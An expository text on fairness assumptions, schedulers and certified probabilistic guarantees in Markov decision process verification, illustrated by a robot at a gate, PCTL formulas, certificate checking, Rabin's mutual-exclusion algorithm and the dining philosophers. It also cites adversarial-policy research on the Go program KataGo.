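# Fairness assumptions in certified probabilistic guarantees for learned agents

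## What a guarantee of eventual service says

Probabilistic verification is the part of computer science that proves statements such as "this will happen with probability at least 0.9" about systems that involve chance. These systems include communication protocols, randomised algorithms and learned agents, which are robots or programs whose behaviour comes from training instead of a programmer's instructions. The buyer of a learned agent often wants a guarantee of eventual service, meaning that, with at least a stated probability, the robot will eventually get through the gate, or the program will eventually answer the request, whatever the surroundings do. Taken literally, "whatever the surroundings do" is nearly always too strong, because the surroundings could block any agent for ever. The issuer therefore adds a fairness assumption, a condition that rules out such surroundings.

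Fairness here concerns how choices are made over an unlimited stretch of time, not bias between groups of people, which is the word's usual meaning in machine learning. For example, a lift is fair if it eventually stops at every floor where someone has pressed the button, so one that ignores a call from the fourth floor for ever is unfair.

### Chance, free choice and a gate

Most of this work uses the Markov decision process (MDP) as its model. In each state of an MDP, someone picks one of the available options, and the next state is then random, with probabilities that depend on the state and the option. *Probabilistic Model Checking*, a lecture by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, gives a small example. A process has a message to send. Either it waits a step because the channel is not ready, or it sends, and then the message arrives with probability 0.99 and the process has to start over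 with probability 0.01. Whether a sent message arrives is a matter of chance, but whether the channel is ready is a free choice (the usual term is "nondeterministic"), and the model attaches no probability to it. This is different from attaching a probability of one half, because a free choice may go the same way every time, alternate, or depend on everything that has happened so far.

The lecture names some situations that call for free choices. Several components may run side by side, and it may be unknown which one moves next. The environment may be unknown, as with an attacker on a security protocol. Or the designer may know only a range for some parameter, such as the minimum and maximum of a message delay. A learned agent working in somebody else's building mostly faces the second situation, an unknown environment.

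A robot and a gate-keeper make an MDP small enough to work through by hand. The robot has finished training, so its policy, the rule by which it chooses its own actions, no longer changes, and only the keeper has anything left to decide. The robot starts in the state "wait". At each step the keeper picks "hold", "open" or "divert", and chance does the rest:

| Keeper's option | Robot served | Robot back in "wait" | Robot lost |
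|---|---|---|---|
| hold | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| open | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| divert | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

A robot that enters the "served" or "lost" state stays there. "Divert" is like a rough detour on which half the robots are lost.

A scheduler is a rule that fixes the keeper's next option for every history of states and options. One scheduler diverts at once, and the robot then reaches "served" with probability 0.5. Another opens the first time and diverts if the robot comes back, which gives 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.94. The probability that the robot gets through is defined only once a scheduler has fixed every choice, so that only chance remains.

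Other papers call schedulers adversaries, strategies or policies. When the agent is learned, it is safer to keep "policy" for the agent and "scheduler" for its environment, because training shapes the agent's policy to make service likely, and we can't assume the same of the scheduler.

The verifier does not know which scheduler the real keeper will follow, and so takes the worst-case probability of service, the smallest that any admissible scheduler produces. Fairness assumptions determine which schedulers are admissible. Strictly speaking, the worst-case probability is an infimum, or greatest lower bound, and *Liveness of Randomised Parameterised Systems under Arbitrary Schedulers (Technical Report)* (2016) defines it that way for any class of schedulers. If the MDP is finite and the class contains all schedulers, one of them attains the bound, as Katoen (2018) notes in *Modeling and Verification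 of Probabilistic Systems*, so the infimum is also a minimum.

### The keeper who always holds

At the gate, the minimum probability of service over all schedulers is 0. This minimum occurs when the keeper always chooses "hold", which leaves the robot in "wait", so its chance of having got through is exactly 0 after any number of steps. Training the robot better, so that the 0.9 rises to 0.999, doesn't change the minimum, because this keeper never takes the action to which that probability applies. A certificate over all schedulers could therefore guarantee only that service happens with probability at least 0, which is true of any robot.

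Baier, Hermanns and Katoen (2019) give a simpler example in their survey of the field, *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking*. Their MDP has a state with two options, stay or move to the target, and neither option involves chance. Over all schedulers, the minimum probability of reaching the target is 0. If a scheduler that keeps returning to the state must eventually take the move, the minimum is 1. The model is identical in both cases, and only the set of schedulers considered changes. The effect is smaller at the gate, where the worst case is 0.5 once keepers who end up holding for ever are excluded, because a keeper may still divert.

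One argument for leaving out keepers who never open is based on what schedulers represent in practice. *Analysis of Probabilistic Basic Parallel Processes* (2014) gives the example of an operating system, which shares a processor among programs, and treats it as a minimum requirement that waiting processes eventually get their turn. A scheduler that starves a process forever is mathematically possible, but it doesn't describe an operating system anyone would use. A keeper whose job is to let robots through is a similar case. The guarantee is about the robot, and a keeper who never opens has not done that job.

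Another defence appeals to probability. If at every step there is some fixed positive chance that the keeper opens, then he opens sooner or later with probability 1, and the case where he never does can be ignored. *Ensuring Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (2019) raises two objections. The first is that the chance may stay positive but shrink so fast that eventual opening is not certain. A keeper who opens with probability 1/4 at the first step, 1/8 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on will, with probability about 0.58, never open at all. The second is that modellers often include a behaviour without knowing whether it can occur. This seems more worrying for a deployed robot. If the gate's motor has rusted solid, the model still includes "open" but the real gate cannot open, so a guarantee that rests on fairness is void, however carefully it was computed.

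### Why safety does not have this problem

Verifiers sort requirements into safety and liveness. A safety requirement is that something bad never happens, for instance that the robot never gets lost. If a run violates it, the record up to the moment of the violation proves it. A liveness requirement is that something good eventually happens, for instance that the robot gets served. No finite record can prove that a run violates a liveness requirement, because the good thing might still happen at the next step.

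The keeper who holds for ever is the worst case for liveness, because his robots never get through, but the best case for safety, because he never loses one. Excluding him therefore cannot improve the worst case for safety. The worst keeper for safety diverts at once and loses half the robots. No fairness assumption excludes him, because he has no choices left after one step and so never ignores an option for ever.

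The same reasoning works in general. Baier, Hermanns and Katoen start from the scheduler most likely to reach a given state, here the bad one. They leave its behaviour unchanged until the bad state is reached or can no longer be reached, and make it behave fairly from then on. The altered scheduler is fair and reaches the bad state with the same probability as the original. The argument requires only that the fairness assumption be realisable, meaning that from every state some scheduler can satisfy it with probability 1. *Model Checking Probabilistic Multiparty Session Types* (2026) applies the result to protocols among several communicating parties. The largest probability of deadlock, a state in which nobody can proceed, is the same over fair schedulers as over all schedulers, so an upper bound on that probability holds whether or not the parties take fair turns.

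This shortcut does not work for liveness. A scheduler can prevent service by never becoming fair, in which case there is no later point at which it switches to fair behaviour. If a certificate contains both a safety clause and a service clause, the fairness assumption should be attached only to the service clause.

### The promise in symbols

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is a common notation for such promises. "Served eventually with probability at least p" reads

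P≥p [ F served ]

where F means "eventually" (some authors write ◇ instead). The symbol P≥p requires that the condition in brackets have probability at least p under every scheduler. This "under every scheduler" is part of the meaning of P, though nothing in the formula shows it. To check the formula in the state "wait", a verifier computes the worst-case probability there and compares it with p.

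Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a variant of P for guarantees under fairness, which ranges over a chosen class of schedulers named beside the formula. Their example class uses a simple form of fairness, in which a run that visits a state infinitely often also takes each of that state's options infinitely often. At the gate, the formula P≥0.5 [ F served ] is false over all schedulers and true over the fair ones, so a certificate that prints the formula without the class omits information needed to interpret it.

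A failed formula is easy to misread. Katoen points out that in an MDP the negation of "above p under every scheduler" is "at most p under some scheduler", so a failure does not mean that every scheduler gives at most p. If P≥0.9 [ F served ] fails at the gate, even with the fairness assumption, the robot may still get through more than nine times in ten with the keeper it actually meets.

Probability 1 is also slightly weaker than certainty. Even if the keeper always opens, there is a possible run in which the robot returns to "wait" at every step and is never served or lost. That run has probability 0, since repeated multiplication by 0.08 goes to 0, and the formula P≥1 [ F (served or lost) ] still holds against this keeper. A purely logical requirement that every run reach one of the two final states would fail.

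A guarantee of eventual service sets no deadline. PCTL has a separate form, P≥p [ F≤k served ], for service within k steps. Ordinary fairness doesn't help establish this guarantee, because a keeper can hold for k steps and act fairly afterwards. The worst-case probability of service within k steps is therefore 0 for every k, with or without the fairness assumption, unless the assumption also limits how many times in a row the keeper may hold.

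### Two meanings of "every request is served"

So far the robot has come to the gate once. Suppose that it returns with a new request after each success. The promise "every request is served with probability at least 0.98" can then mean two very different things.

It can mean that each request, at the moment the robot makes it, has probability at least 0.98 of success. In PCTL the condition is

request → P≥0.98 [ F served ]

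and it has to hold in every state that the system can reach. Kwiatkowska and colleagues use a formula of this shape to explain how the checking works: whenever a process is trying to send and has not failed, the probability that it succeeds without failing first is above 0.95.

Or it can mean that the whole infinite series of requests succeeds, with no exception anywhere in it, with probability at least 0.98. This one reads

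P≥0.98 [ G (request → F served) ]

where G means "always". The change looks minor, since P has only moved to the front. But the result is no longer a PCTL formula, because PCTL does not allow F inside G without another P in between. It belongs to a larger class, the ω-regular properties, which are requirements on infinite runs that a finite automaton can recognise.

A promise about each request is much weaker than a promise about the whole series. Suppose the robot succeeds on each request with probability 0.98, which is close to its success rate with a keeper who always opens, and that the requests are independent. Two in a row succeed with probability 0.98² ≈ 0.96, and thirty in a row with probability 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55. From the thirty-fifth request onwards, an unbroken record is less likely than not. An infinite series succeeds with probability 0, so the robot meets the per-request promise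 at 0.98 but cannot meet the whole-series promise at any level above 0. At one request a day, a buyer who mistook the per-request promise for a whole-series promise will probably see a failure by the end of the fifth week. For thirty successes in a row with probability 0.95, the per-request probability has to be about 0.998.

The robot can still be useful even though its probability of serving every request in an infinite series is 0. If operators replace each robot that is lost, robots of this kind serve about 98 requests in 100 indefinitely. That rate is fine for carrying parcels but may be unacceptable where one failure ends the whole enterprise.

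If the per-request promise holds in every reachable state against every admissible scheduler, it holds after any history, so n requests in a row succeed with probability at least 0.98ⁿ. This bound does not require independence and holds even if the keeper's behavior depends on earlier requests. The guarantee is weaker if 0.98 is only each request's average over all possible histories. Adding up the failure probabilities then gives a safe lower bound of 1 − 30 × 0.02 = 0.4 for thirty requests, and no guarantee at all for fifty. The actual probability may be higher. If every failure has a single cause, such as a motor that is dead from the start in one gate out of fifty, the infinite series of requests also succeeds with probability 0.98.

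An infinite series of independent requests can also have a positive probability of succeeding throughout if the failure probability falls quickly enough from one request to the next. If the failure probabilities are 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and so on, halving each time, they sum to 0.04, and the whole series succeeds with probability at least 0.96. The failure probability might fall this way for an agent that keeps improving in service, but not for one with a frozen policy at an unchanging gate.

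The two promises also take different amounts of computation to check. For PCTL formulas without deadlines, Katoen gives a running time polynomial in the size of the MDP and linear in the size of the formula. For the whole-series kind, the verifier first translates the requirement into an automaton. Baier, Hermanns and Katoen report that this automaton can be doubly exponential in the size of the requirement, and that no method avoids this in the worst case. But the automaton for "every request eventually gets an answer" needs only a couple of states, so running time should seldom decide which promise to make.

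### What a certificate adds to a test

A tester could send the robot to the gate a thousand times and count the successes, but the count would apply only to the keeper on duty during the test. The test also could not refute a claim of eventual service, because a robot still waiting when the test ended might have got through later. A certificate covers every keeper, or scheduler, that the fairness assumption admits, including those never tested.

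In the strict sense, a certificate also lets somebody else check a verification tool's answer independently. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024) describes certifying algorithms, which return their verdict together with an object that can be checked in this way. The check is useful because verification tools have bugs of their own. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) lists programming mistakes, unsound algorithms, rounding errors and faults in third-party libraries.

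Their certificate for a lower bound on the worst-case probability attaches two numbers to each state: x, the claimed probability, and a rank r, which is a whole number or infinity. The target has x = 1 and r = 0. For every other state a checker confirms the following:

- Whichever option the environment picks, x is no larger than the average of x over the possible next states.
- Whichever option the environment picks, r is at least one more than the smallest rank among the possible next states.
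- If x is above 0, then r is finite.

The gate example shows why the rank is needed. A claim of x = 0.5 for "wait" passes the condition on x, because the average over next states is 0.5 under "hold" and "divert" and 0.94 under "open". But the true minimum over all schedulers is 0. The rank condition rules out the claim because "hold" leads only back to "wait", so the rank of "wait" would have to be at least one more than itself. Only an infinite rank satisfies this, and an infinite rank forces x to be 0. If "hold" is deleted from the model, x = 0.5 and r = 1 pass every condition. Deleting it is too crude for a real certificate, since a fair keeper may hold sometimes, as long as he does not hold forever.

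Chatterjee and colleagues built such certificates into Storm, an established verification tool, and wrote a separate checker whose correctness they proved with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The checks helped them find bugs in their own additions to Storm. A standard method using ordinary floating-point arithmetic produced many invalid certificates, probably because of rounding. Together, an exact method and a more careful floating-point method solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark problems. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) has since extended checkable certificates to ω-regular properties, which include promises about a whole infinite series.

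A proof that has been checked still applies only to the model. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a robot that starts at distance 10 from its target. At each step it moves 0.01 forwards with probability 3/4 or slips back 0.01 with probability 1/4, so the distance shrinks by 0.005 per step on average. The distance is then a supermartingale certificate, a function on states whose expected value does not rise, and here the steady average decrease proves that the robot arrives with probability 1. If a slope between positions 3 and 7 makes slipping more likely, the average decrease there is less than 0.005 and the certificate's condition fails, however slight the slope. On a gentle slope the robot still arrives with probability 1, but the certificate no longer proves it.

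## Deciding which environment choices are random and which are free

Before computing anything, the verifier has to decide which events in the agent's environment to assign probabilities to. Each event is one of four kinds: a chance event with a known probability, a chance event with a probability known only within an interval, a free choice by the environment, or the agent's own choice. A mistake here is hard to catch because every later check assumes the model is correct.

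### Sorting the events

Three questions, in this order, sort most events:

1. Does the agent's trained policy decide the event? If so, it is the agent's own choice.
2. If not, does a random mechanism produce it, with odds that depend only on the current state and option, and not on the earlier history or on anyone's wish to see the robot fail? If the answer is no, or if nobody knows, the event is a free choice.
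3. If there is such a mechanism, does the evidence settle the probability? If it does, the verifier enters that number. If the evidence only places the probability between two limits, the verifier enters the interval.

The gatekeeper's decision to hold, open or divert fails the second question because he may change his habits at any time and for any reason. The robot's outcome after he opens the gate can pass if it depends on wheels, floor and sensors that nobody adjusts.

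Assigning a known probability to a choice requires the most evidence. *Model Checking Linear-Time Properties of Probabilistic Systems* (Baier, Größer and Ciesinski, 2009) gives two typical cases: coin tosses that a programmer writes into an algorithm, and components that occasionally fail, such as a channel that loses messages or a sensor that returns a wrong value. The program text determines the probability of a coin toss, provided the random-number generator is sound. For a component, someone must measure the failure rate under the conditions the robot will meet. Measurements have errors, so an interval is usually better than a single value.

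A free choice needs no evidence, because it makes no claim about how often each option occurs. Baier and colleagues list human users, processes that run side by side, and abstraction as sources of free choices. Abstraction is easy to overlook. Suppose the gate's software opens it faster when the battery is full, but the modeller leaves the battery out to keep the model small. Nothing in the model then determines the speed, so it has to become a free choice.

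The verifier can use the agent's frozen policy to decide how to model the agent's own choices. If the policy is randomized, its probabilities are known, and the verifier can write them into the model. If the agent keeps learning in service, its later choices no longer follow from the policy that the verifier examined, so the model has to either include the learning rule or treat those choices as free.

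| Kind of event | Evidence that justifies it | What goes wrong if another kind ends up here |
|---|---|---|
| Known probability | A random mechanism with settled odds that nobody can influence | A free choice filed here restricts the guarantee to one scheduler |
| Probability within an interval | The same kind of mechanism, with limits on its odds | A free choice filed here may stray outside the limits |
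| Free choice | None | A chance event filed here can drag the guarantee down to 0 |
| Agent's own choice | The frozen policy decides it | An environment's choice filed here turns the worst case into the best case |

Errors in the last row overstate the robot's chance of success the most. If the verifier lets the robot choose among "hold", "open" and "divert", it will always pick "open" and get through with probability 0.9/0.92 ≈ 0.978. If the keeper chooses instead, the minimum probability over all schedulers is 0. The figure 0.978 is the correct answer to a different problem, controller synthesis. Baier and colleagues explain that in this problem an engineer controls the choices and looks for the scheduler that makes success most likely. The opposite mistake is to treat the robot's own movements as free. The worst case then includes a robot that never walks through an open gate, which doesn't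 describe the robot on sale.

Modeling a chance event as a free choice is safer than modeling a free choice as a chance event. A chance event is equivalent to a scheduler that chooses at random with fixed probabilities, and no such scheduler gives a lower probability of success than the worst deterministic one. The computed minimum can therefore be too low but not too high. However, it may be so low that it guarantees nothing. If the outcome of "open" is modeled as a free choice, a scheduler can choose the outcome in which the robot is lost on the first attempt, so the minimum is 0 even when the keeper always opens.

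### When only an interval is known

Suppose that trials of the open gate show only that the robot gets through with a probability between 0.85 and 0.93 and is lost with a probability between 0.01 and 0.05. Otherwise it returns to "wait". If the keeper always opens the gate, the robot keeps trying until it is served or lost, so its probability of service is the chance of getting through divided by the chance of either getting through or being lost. The lowest value the intervals allow is 0.85/(0.85 + 0.05) ≈ 0.944. A guarantee of 0.97 would therefore fail, even though it would hold if the probabilities were the single values 0.9 and 0.02.

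An interval can mean either that a probability has one fixed but unknown value, or that it may change from step to step within the limits. For the gate with a keeper who always opens, both readings give 0.944, because the same values are worst every time. The readings can give different results when a robot has to pass two gates. Suppose a lamp at each gate is red with unknown probability q, between 0.2 and 0.8, and the first gate lets the robot through on green and the second on red. If q is fixed, the robot passes both gates with probability (1 − q)q, which is at least 0.16. If q may change between the gates, it can be 0.8 at the first and 0.2 at the second, which lowers the probability of passing both to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

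Letting the value change is the cautious reading, because it includes every fixed value. It also fits ordinary worst-case computation, since the scheduler picks a number from the interval at each step, as it would pick an option. A verifier who wants the better figure of 0.16 has to show that q is the same at both gates and use a method that requires the two choices to be equal.

If the lower end of the interval is 0.01, the keeper opens with at least that probability at every step, whatever has happened before. He therefore opens eventually with probability 1, and no fairness assumption is needed. If the lower end is 0, the model again allows a keeper who always holds. But a lower bound of 0.01 that applies whatever has happened before is a strong claim about a person, and a record of how often he opened last month does not establish it.

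### Training frequencies describe one scheduler

Thousands of training encounters with a keeper don't give us probabilities for his free choices, even if the log records how often he chose each option. As Saias explains in *Proving Probabilistic Correctness Statements*, each scheduler produces its own probability distribution over runs, so a system with free choices has no single distribution to estimate.

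Suppose the training keeper opens 70% of the time, holds 20% and diverts 10%, at random. The robot's probability p of getting through satisfies

p = 0.7 × (0.9 + 0.08p) + 0.2p + 0.1 × 0.5

which gives p ≈ 0.914. More training data would pin this number down more precisely, but it would remain the number for that keeper. A keeper who always diverts still serves only half the robots, however long the log. The frequencies may also depend on the robot. A keeper who notices that it waits patiently may start to hold more often, and then the log no longer describes even him.

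The log can still be used to estimate how often the robot gets through *after* the keeper has opened the gate, because that outcome is random, but only if the model's state records everything that affects it. This condition is easy to violate. Suppose the robot passes an open gate with probability 0.98 on a dry floor and 0.5 on a wet one, and the floor was dry in five sixths of the trials. The estimate from the log is then 0.9. If the keeper opens the gate only when the floor is wet, however, the robot's probability is 0.5 at each attempt, so the 0.9 depends on the keeper's free choice of when to open. Adding the floor's condition to the state fixes this, because the model then has separate probabilities for an open gate on wet and dry floors.

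KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, is a learned example on a much larger scale. It learned mainly by playing against versions of itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They won by steering it into positions where it made serious blunders, not by playing Go well.

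KataGo's opponent is part of its environment and therefore a scheduler. KataGo was strong against its training opponents, but it wins less than 3% of games against the most effective opponent found so far. Its worst-case probability of winning, over all opponents, is therefore also below 3%. A fairness assumption would not exclude this opponent, because it makes legal moves until the game ends and so does not stall. In this respect it is more like the keeper who diverts at once than the keeper who always holds.

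The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, so the weakness was not specific to one program. Human experts could learn the strategy and consistently beat superhuman programs without a computer's help, so the opponent needs no access to the program's internals during play. Wang and colleagues found that the core weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained against the attack. This is not very surprising if each opponent is viewed as a scheduler, since adding one more to the training set still leaves out most of the others. A failed search for a winning opponent also proves little, because each opponent tried gives only an upper limit on the worst-case probability, and a certificate needs a lower limit.

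### What the scheduler can see

The worst case also depends on what the scheduler knows when it chooses. In the usual definition, it knows the full history, including the result of every past coin toss, but not the results of future tosses. Lynch, Saias and Segala, in *Proving Time Bounds for Randomized Distributed Algorithms*, describe a range from this scheduler down to an "oblivious" one, which knows nothing about the run and has to fix its choices in advance. A few algorithms work even against a scheduler that knows future tosses. *Symmetric and economical solutions to the mutual exclusion problem* gives some for sharing a resource that only one process may use at a time.

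*Quantitative Model Checking Revisited*, by Giro and D'Argenio, uses a guessing game to show how the information available to a scheduler affects probabilities. One man tosses a coin and hides it, and another guesses heads or tails. The guess is a free choice. A scheduler with the full history can make it depend on the hidden coin, so the largest probability of a correct guess is 1 and the smallest is 0. If the guess may depend only on what the guesser can observe, both probabilities are 1/2.

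The same thing happens at a gate with two lanes. The robot tosses a coin to pick a lane, and the keeper blocks one lane. If he sees the toss first, he can stop the robot every time, so its worst-case probability of getting through is 0. If he must choose before the toss, the robot gets through with probability 1/2, and if it can keep trying with a fresh toss each time, it eventually gets through with probability 1. The guarantee depends on whether the keeper chooses before or after the toss, so a model with the right probabilities but the wrong order of events will give the wrong answer.

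A scheduler that can see the results of coin tosses and decide which tosses take place can also invalidate an argument from independence, even when the coins are fair. In an example by Lynch and colleagues, processes P and Q each have a fair coin, and a proof relies on P getting heads and Q getting tails. The probability would be 1/4 if both always tossed, but a scheduler that has seen P's toss can let Q toss only if P got heads. Among the runs in which both toss, the probability is then 1/2. A scheduler that lets Q toss only if P got tails makes it 0. Lynch and colleagues repair the argument by counting a toss that never happens as a success, which makes the probability at least 1/4 for every scheduler. The proof then has to show that the desired result also follows when a toss is missing.

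No algorithm can compute the answer in general if each scheduler has exactly the knowledge that the real keeper has, though that seems the natural choice. Giro and D'Argenio study distributed schedulers, in which each component makes its free choices using only what it can observe. They prove that no algorithm can compute the largest probability of reaching a given set of states over such schedulers, or even approximate it to within a chosen error. The result extends to checking PCTL formulas, the notation used above for promises of service.

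Their proof starts from probabilistic finite automata, machines that read a string of letters and move at random after each letter. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can approximate the highest probability with which some string leads such a machine to its accepting state. A blind scheduler chooses such a string, since it picks one letter after another without seeing the machine's current state. When the goal is to reach a target, a scheduler that sees the current state can do as well as possible by always choosing the same option in each state, so there are only finitely many candidates to compare. A blind scheduler can't base its choices on the state, and there is no limit on how long the best string may be.

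Baier and colleagues consider schedulers that cannot tell certain states apart. No algorithm can decide whether any such scheduler makes the system visit a given set of states infinitely often with positive probability. But the corresponding questions about probabilities of 0 or 1 are decidable for safety requirements and some special forms of liveness.

A verifier can still compute the worst case over schedulers with full knowledge. The result remains a valid lower bound if the real keeper knows less, though it may be very loose, as the two-lane gate shows. Giro, D'Argenio and Ferrer Fioriti (2014), in *Distributed probabilistic input/output automata*, show how to tighten such bounds with standard verification tools. Their method is a form of counterexample-guided refinement that uses the unrealistic schedulers found in one computation to tighten the bound in the next. Full knowledge is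 therefore the sensible default unless there is a definite reason why the information cannot reach the scheduler.

### Rabin's lottery

An algorithm that Michael Rabin published in 1982 shows how hard it is to be sure what information is unavailable to a scheduler. The algorithm solves mutual exclusion, in which n processes compete for a resource that only one may use at a time. A deterministic solution that keeps the resource in use and limits how often one process can overtake another needs a shared variable with at least n possible values. Rabin's randomised algorithm uses a number of values that grows like log n.

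Processes compete for the resource by lottery. In each round, every competing process draws a number, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on, up to a limit slightly above log₂ n. A process takes the resource if the resource is free and its number is the highest so far. The scheduler decides which process moves next. Its choice can depend on which processes are waiting, using the resource or leaving, but not on their lottery numbers.

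Rabin claimed that, whatever the scheduler does, a process competing against m − 1 others wins the round with probability at least c/m, where c is about 2/3. The constant comes from the lottery. A single competitor holds the highest number with probability at least 2/3, and by symmetry each competitor is equally likely to hold it. Nearly ten years later, in *An Analysis of Rabin's Randomized Mutual Exclusion Algorithm*, Lynch and Saias (1991) reported that the claim is false and that even a much weaker bound, proportional to 1/n, fails.

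Saias gives two schedulers that break Rabin's bound. One exploits the phrase "against m − 1 others". It gives process 1 a single step while the resource is busy. Once the resource is free, it gives two steps each to processes 2, 3, 4 and so on, until one of them wins. If process 5 wins, exactly five processes have taken part. So in every round with five competitors, process 5 wins and process 1 wins with probability 0, although Rabin's bound puts process 1's probability at 2/15 or more. Under this scheduler, the number of competitors depends on the draw and identifies the winner, even though it looks like a fixed feature of the round.

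The other scheduler works out the hidden numbers. Rabin had foreseen that old lottery numbers might cause trouble. He therefore gave each round a random label from a set of 100, and a process draws a new number if the label it remembers differs from the current one. About one time in a hundred the labels agree by accident, and the process keeps its old number. The attack then goes as follows:

1. The scheduler waits until the resource is free, gives one step to a candidate process, and then gives two steps to each process in a batch of others. If none of them takes the resource, the candidate's number is at least as high as all of theirs.
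2. The scheduler sets this candidate aside and repeats the test with others, until it has a reserve of n/2 processes with high numbers of various sizes.
3. In the round that matters, it lets the other n/2 processes draw while the resource is busy. The victim is among them.
4. When the resource becomes free, it brings in the reserve. If n is large, some process in the reserve almost certainly has the right label by accident and a number that equals the highest one drawn. That process takes the resource before the victim can.

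Saias proves that the victim's probability of winning such a round is at most e⁻³² + cⁿ, for some constant c below 1 (not the c of Rabin's bound). The first term is about 10⁻¹⁴, and the second shrinks exponentially as n grows. The constants in the proof make c extremely close to 1, so this bound falls below 2/(3n) only with roughly three million processes or more. This is enough to refute a claim about all n, but it gives little idea of the danger in a system with fifty processes. The attack on the phrase "against m − 1 others" needs only three processes.

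A fairness assumption does not help, because the scheduler can give the processes in reserve an occasional step, often enough to count as fair but too rarely to disrupt its strategy. With a small change to that strategy, it can shut out a chosen one per cent of the processes each time it lets them compete, with probability close to 1. A larger shared variable does not help either, as long as its number of values grows more slowly than n.

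Saias also shows that the claim would have been true, with the bound 2/(3m), if every competitor drew a new number, the scheduler had to settle who competes before the resource became free, and the code were changed slightly so that only a different label triggered a new draw. Kushilevitz and Rabin (1992), in *Randomized mutual exclusion algorithms revisited*, repaired the algorithm along these lines. As Saias describes it, their version holds the competition for a round before that round begins, and the code itself resets the old numbers. It needs about (log₂ n)² values, which is 100 for 1,024 processes, while a deterministic solution needs at least 1,024. Little improvement is possible, because Kushilevitz, Mansour and colleagues later proved, in *Lower bounds for randomized mutual exclusion*, that treating the processes fairly, in a strong sense, requires a number of bits proportional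 to log log n, and (log₂ n)² values take 2 log₂ log₂ n bits.

Kushilevitz and Rabin attributed the original fault to what the scheduler could infer from the processes' visible behaviour. A learned agent has the same weakness if its guarantee depends on a hidden random choice. For example, a robot that secretly picks a lane at random may turn its wheels before it moves, and a keeper who notices this can tell which lane it chose.

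### Dining philosophers with nothing hidden

The dining philosophers problem represents n processes in a ring, with one resource between each pair of neighbours, as philosophers at a round table who share forks. Each philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all follow the same deterministic rule and pick up the left fork first, they may all end up holding one fork and waiting forever. In an algorithm by Lehmann and Rabin, each hungry philosopher tosses a coin to choose a side, waits for the fork on that side, picks it up, and then checks once for the other fork. He eats if the other fork is free, and otherwise puts the first one down and tosses again.

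Lynch and colleagues proved in 1994 that whenever some philosopher is hungry, some philosopher will be eating within 13 units of time with probability at least 1/8. The scheduler in their theorem may base its choices on the entire past, including every coin toss. Its only restriction is that a philosopher who is ready to take a step must get one within 1 unit of time. The scheduler also controls when philosophers become hungry and when they stop eating, with no time limit on either.

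The proof divides the way to a meal into five stages, each of which has a time and a probability that hold for every scheduler in the class:

| Stage | Time | Probability at least |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers who have finished put down their forks, or someone eats | 2 | 1 |
| Someone is about to toss, or is well placed, or has both forks | 3 | 1 |
| From a state where someone is about to toss, someone is well placed or has both forks | 2 | 1/2 |
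| From a state where someone is well placed, someone has both forks | 5 | 1/4 |
| The philosopher with both forks starts to eat | 1 | 1 |

A philosopher is "well placed" if he has committed himself to one fork, or already holds it, and no neighbour is in a position to keep the other fork from him. The times add up to 13 and the probabilities multiply to 1/8. Multiplying is valid even though the scheduler can react to earlier tosses, because each stage's bound holds from every state where the stage can begin, and whatever a scheduler in this class does after some history, another in the class can do from a fresh start. The bound for a later stage therefore holds whatever happened earlier. Lynch and colleagues prove a general theorem to this effect for every class of schedulers with the second property.

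If nobody is eating after 13 units, the hungry philosopher is still hungry and the bound applies again. After 35 such periods, or 455 units of time, the chance that nobody has eaten is at most (7/8)³⁵, which is just under 0.01. Counting in this way gives an expected wait of at most 8 × 13 = 104 units. Lynch and colleagues get it down to 63 by noting that some failed attempts end early. From the start of the second stage, an attempt succeeds within 10 units with probability at least 1/8, fails after 5 units with probability at most 1/2, and otherwise fails after 10. The bound E on the expected time until someone has both forks therefore satisfies

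E = 1/8 × 10 + 1/2 × (5 + E) + 3/8 × (10 + E)

so E = 60, and the first and last stages add 3.

The bound guarantees only that *some* philosopher eats, so one philosopher may go hungry while his neighbours take turns. On a ring, the algorithm makes progress with probability 1 under every fair scheduler, but *On the generalized dining philosophers problem* shows that it can fail when philosophers and forks are arranged differently.

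Rabin's bound for mutual exclusion relied on hiding the lottery numbers from the scheduler, while the bound for the philosophers relies only on a limit on how long a ready process waits. This limit is much easier to check, because an engineer can measure waiting times but can hardly measure everything a scheduler might infer. The strength of the guarantee also depends on the limit. With a limit of 1 time unit, the philosophers have a deadline of 13 units. If the scheduler only has to let every ready philosopher move eventually, progress still has probability 1, but there is no deadline.

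## Choosing a fairness assumption

A gatekeeper who promises to open "eventually" may mean that he will open for any robot that keeps coming back, or only for one that waits without a break. These are different fairness assumptions, which admit different schedulers and can give the same robot different guarantees. The verifier needs an assumption that rules out a gatekeeper who keeps the robot waiting forever, and someone must be able to explain why the real gatekeeper satisfies it.

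### Weak, strong and unconditional fairness

In *Model Checking Lecture #14*, Katoen writes the standard fairness conditions as formulas about a single run. G means "always" and F means "eventually", so GF means "infinitely often" and FG means "always from some point on".

| Fairness | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | GF taken | The scheduler takes the option infinitely often |
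| Strong | GF available → GF taken | If the option is available infinitely often, the scheduler takes it infinitely often |
| Weak | FG available → GF taken | If the option is available without interruption from some point on, the scheduler takes it infinitely often |

Strong fairness implies weak fairness, because an option that is continuously available from some point on is also available infinitely often. Unconditional fairness implies both, because it requires the option to be taken infinitely often regardless of when it is available.

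Names for fairness assumptions vary. Lehmann, Pnueli and Stavi studied several versions of fairness in *Impartiality, Justice and Fairness* to prove that programs terminate. Their "justice" is weak fairness and their "fairness" is strong fairness, as van Glabbeek and Höfner explain in *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (2018). Some later papers call strong fairness "compassion".

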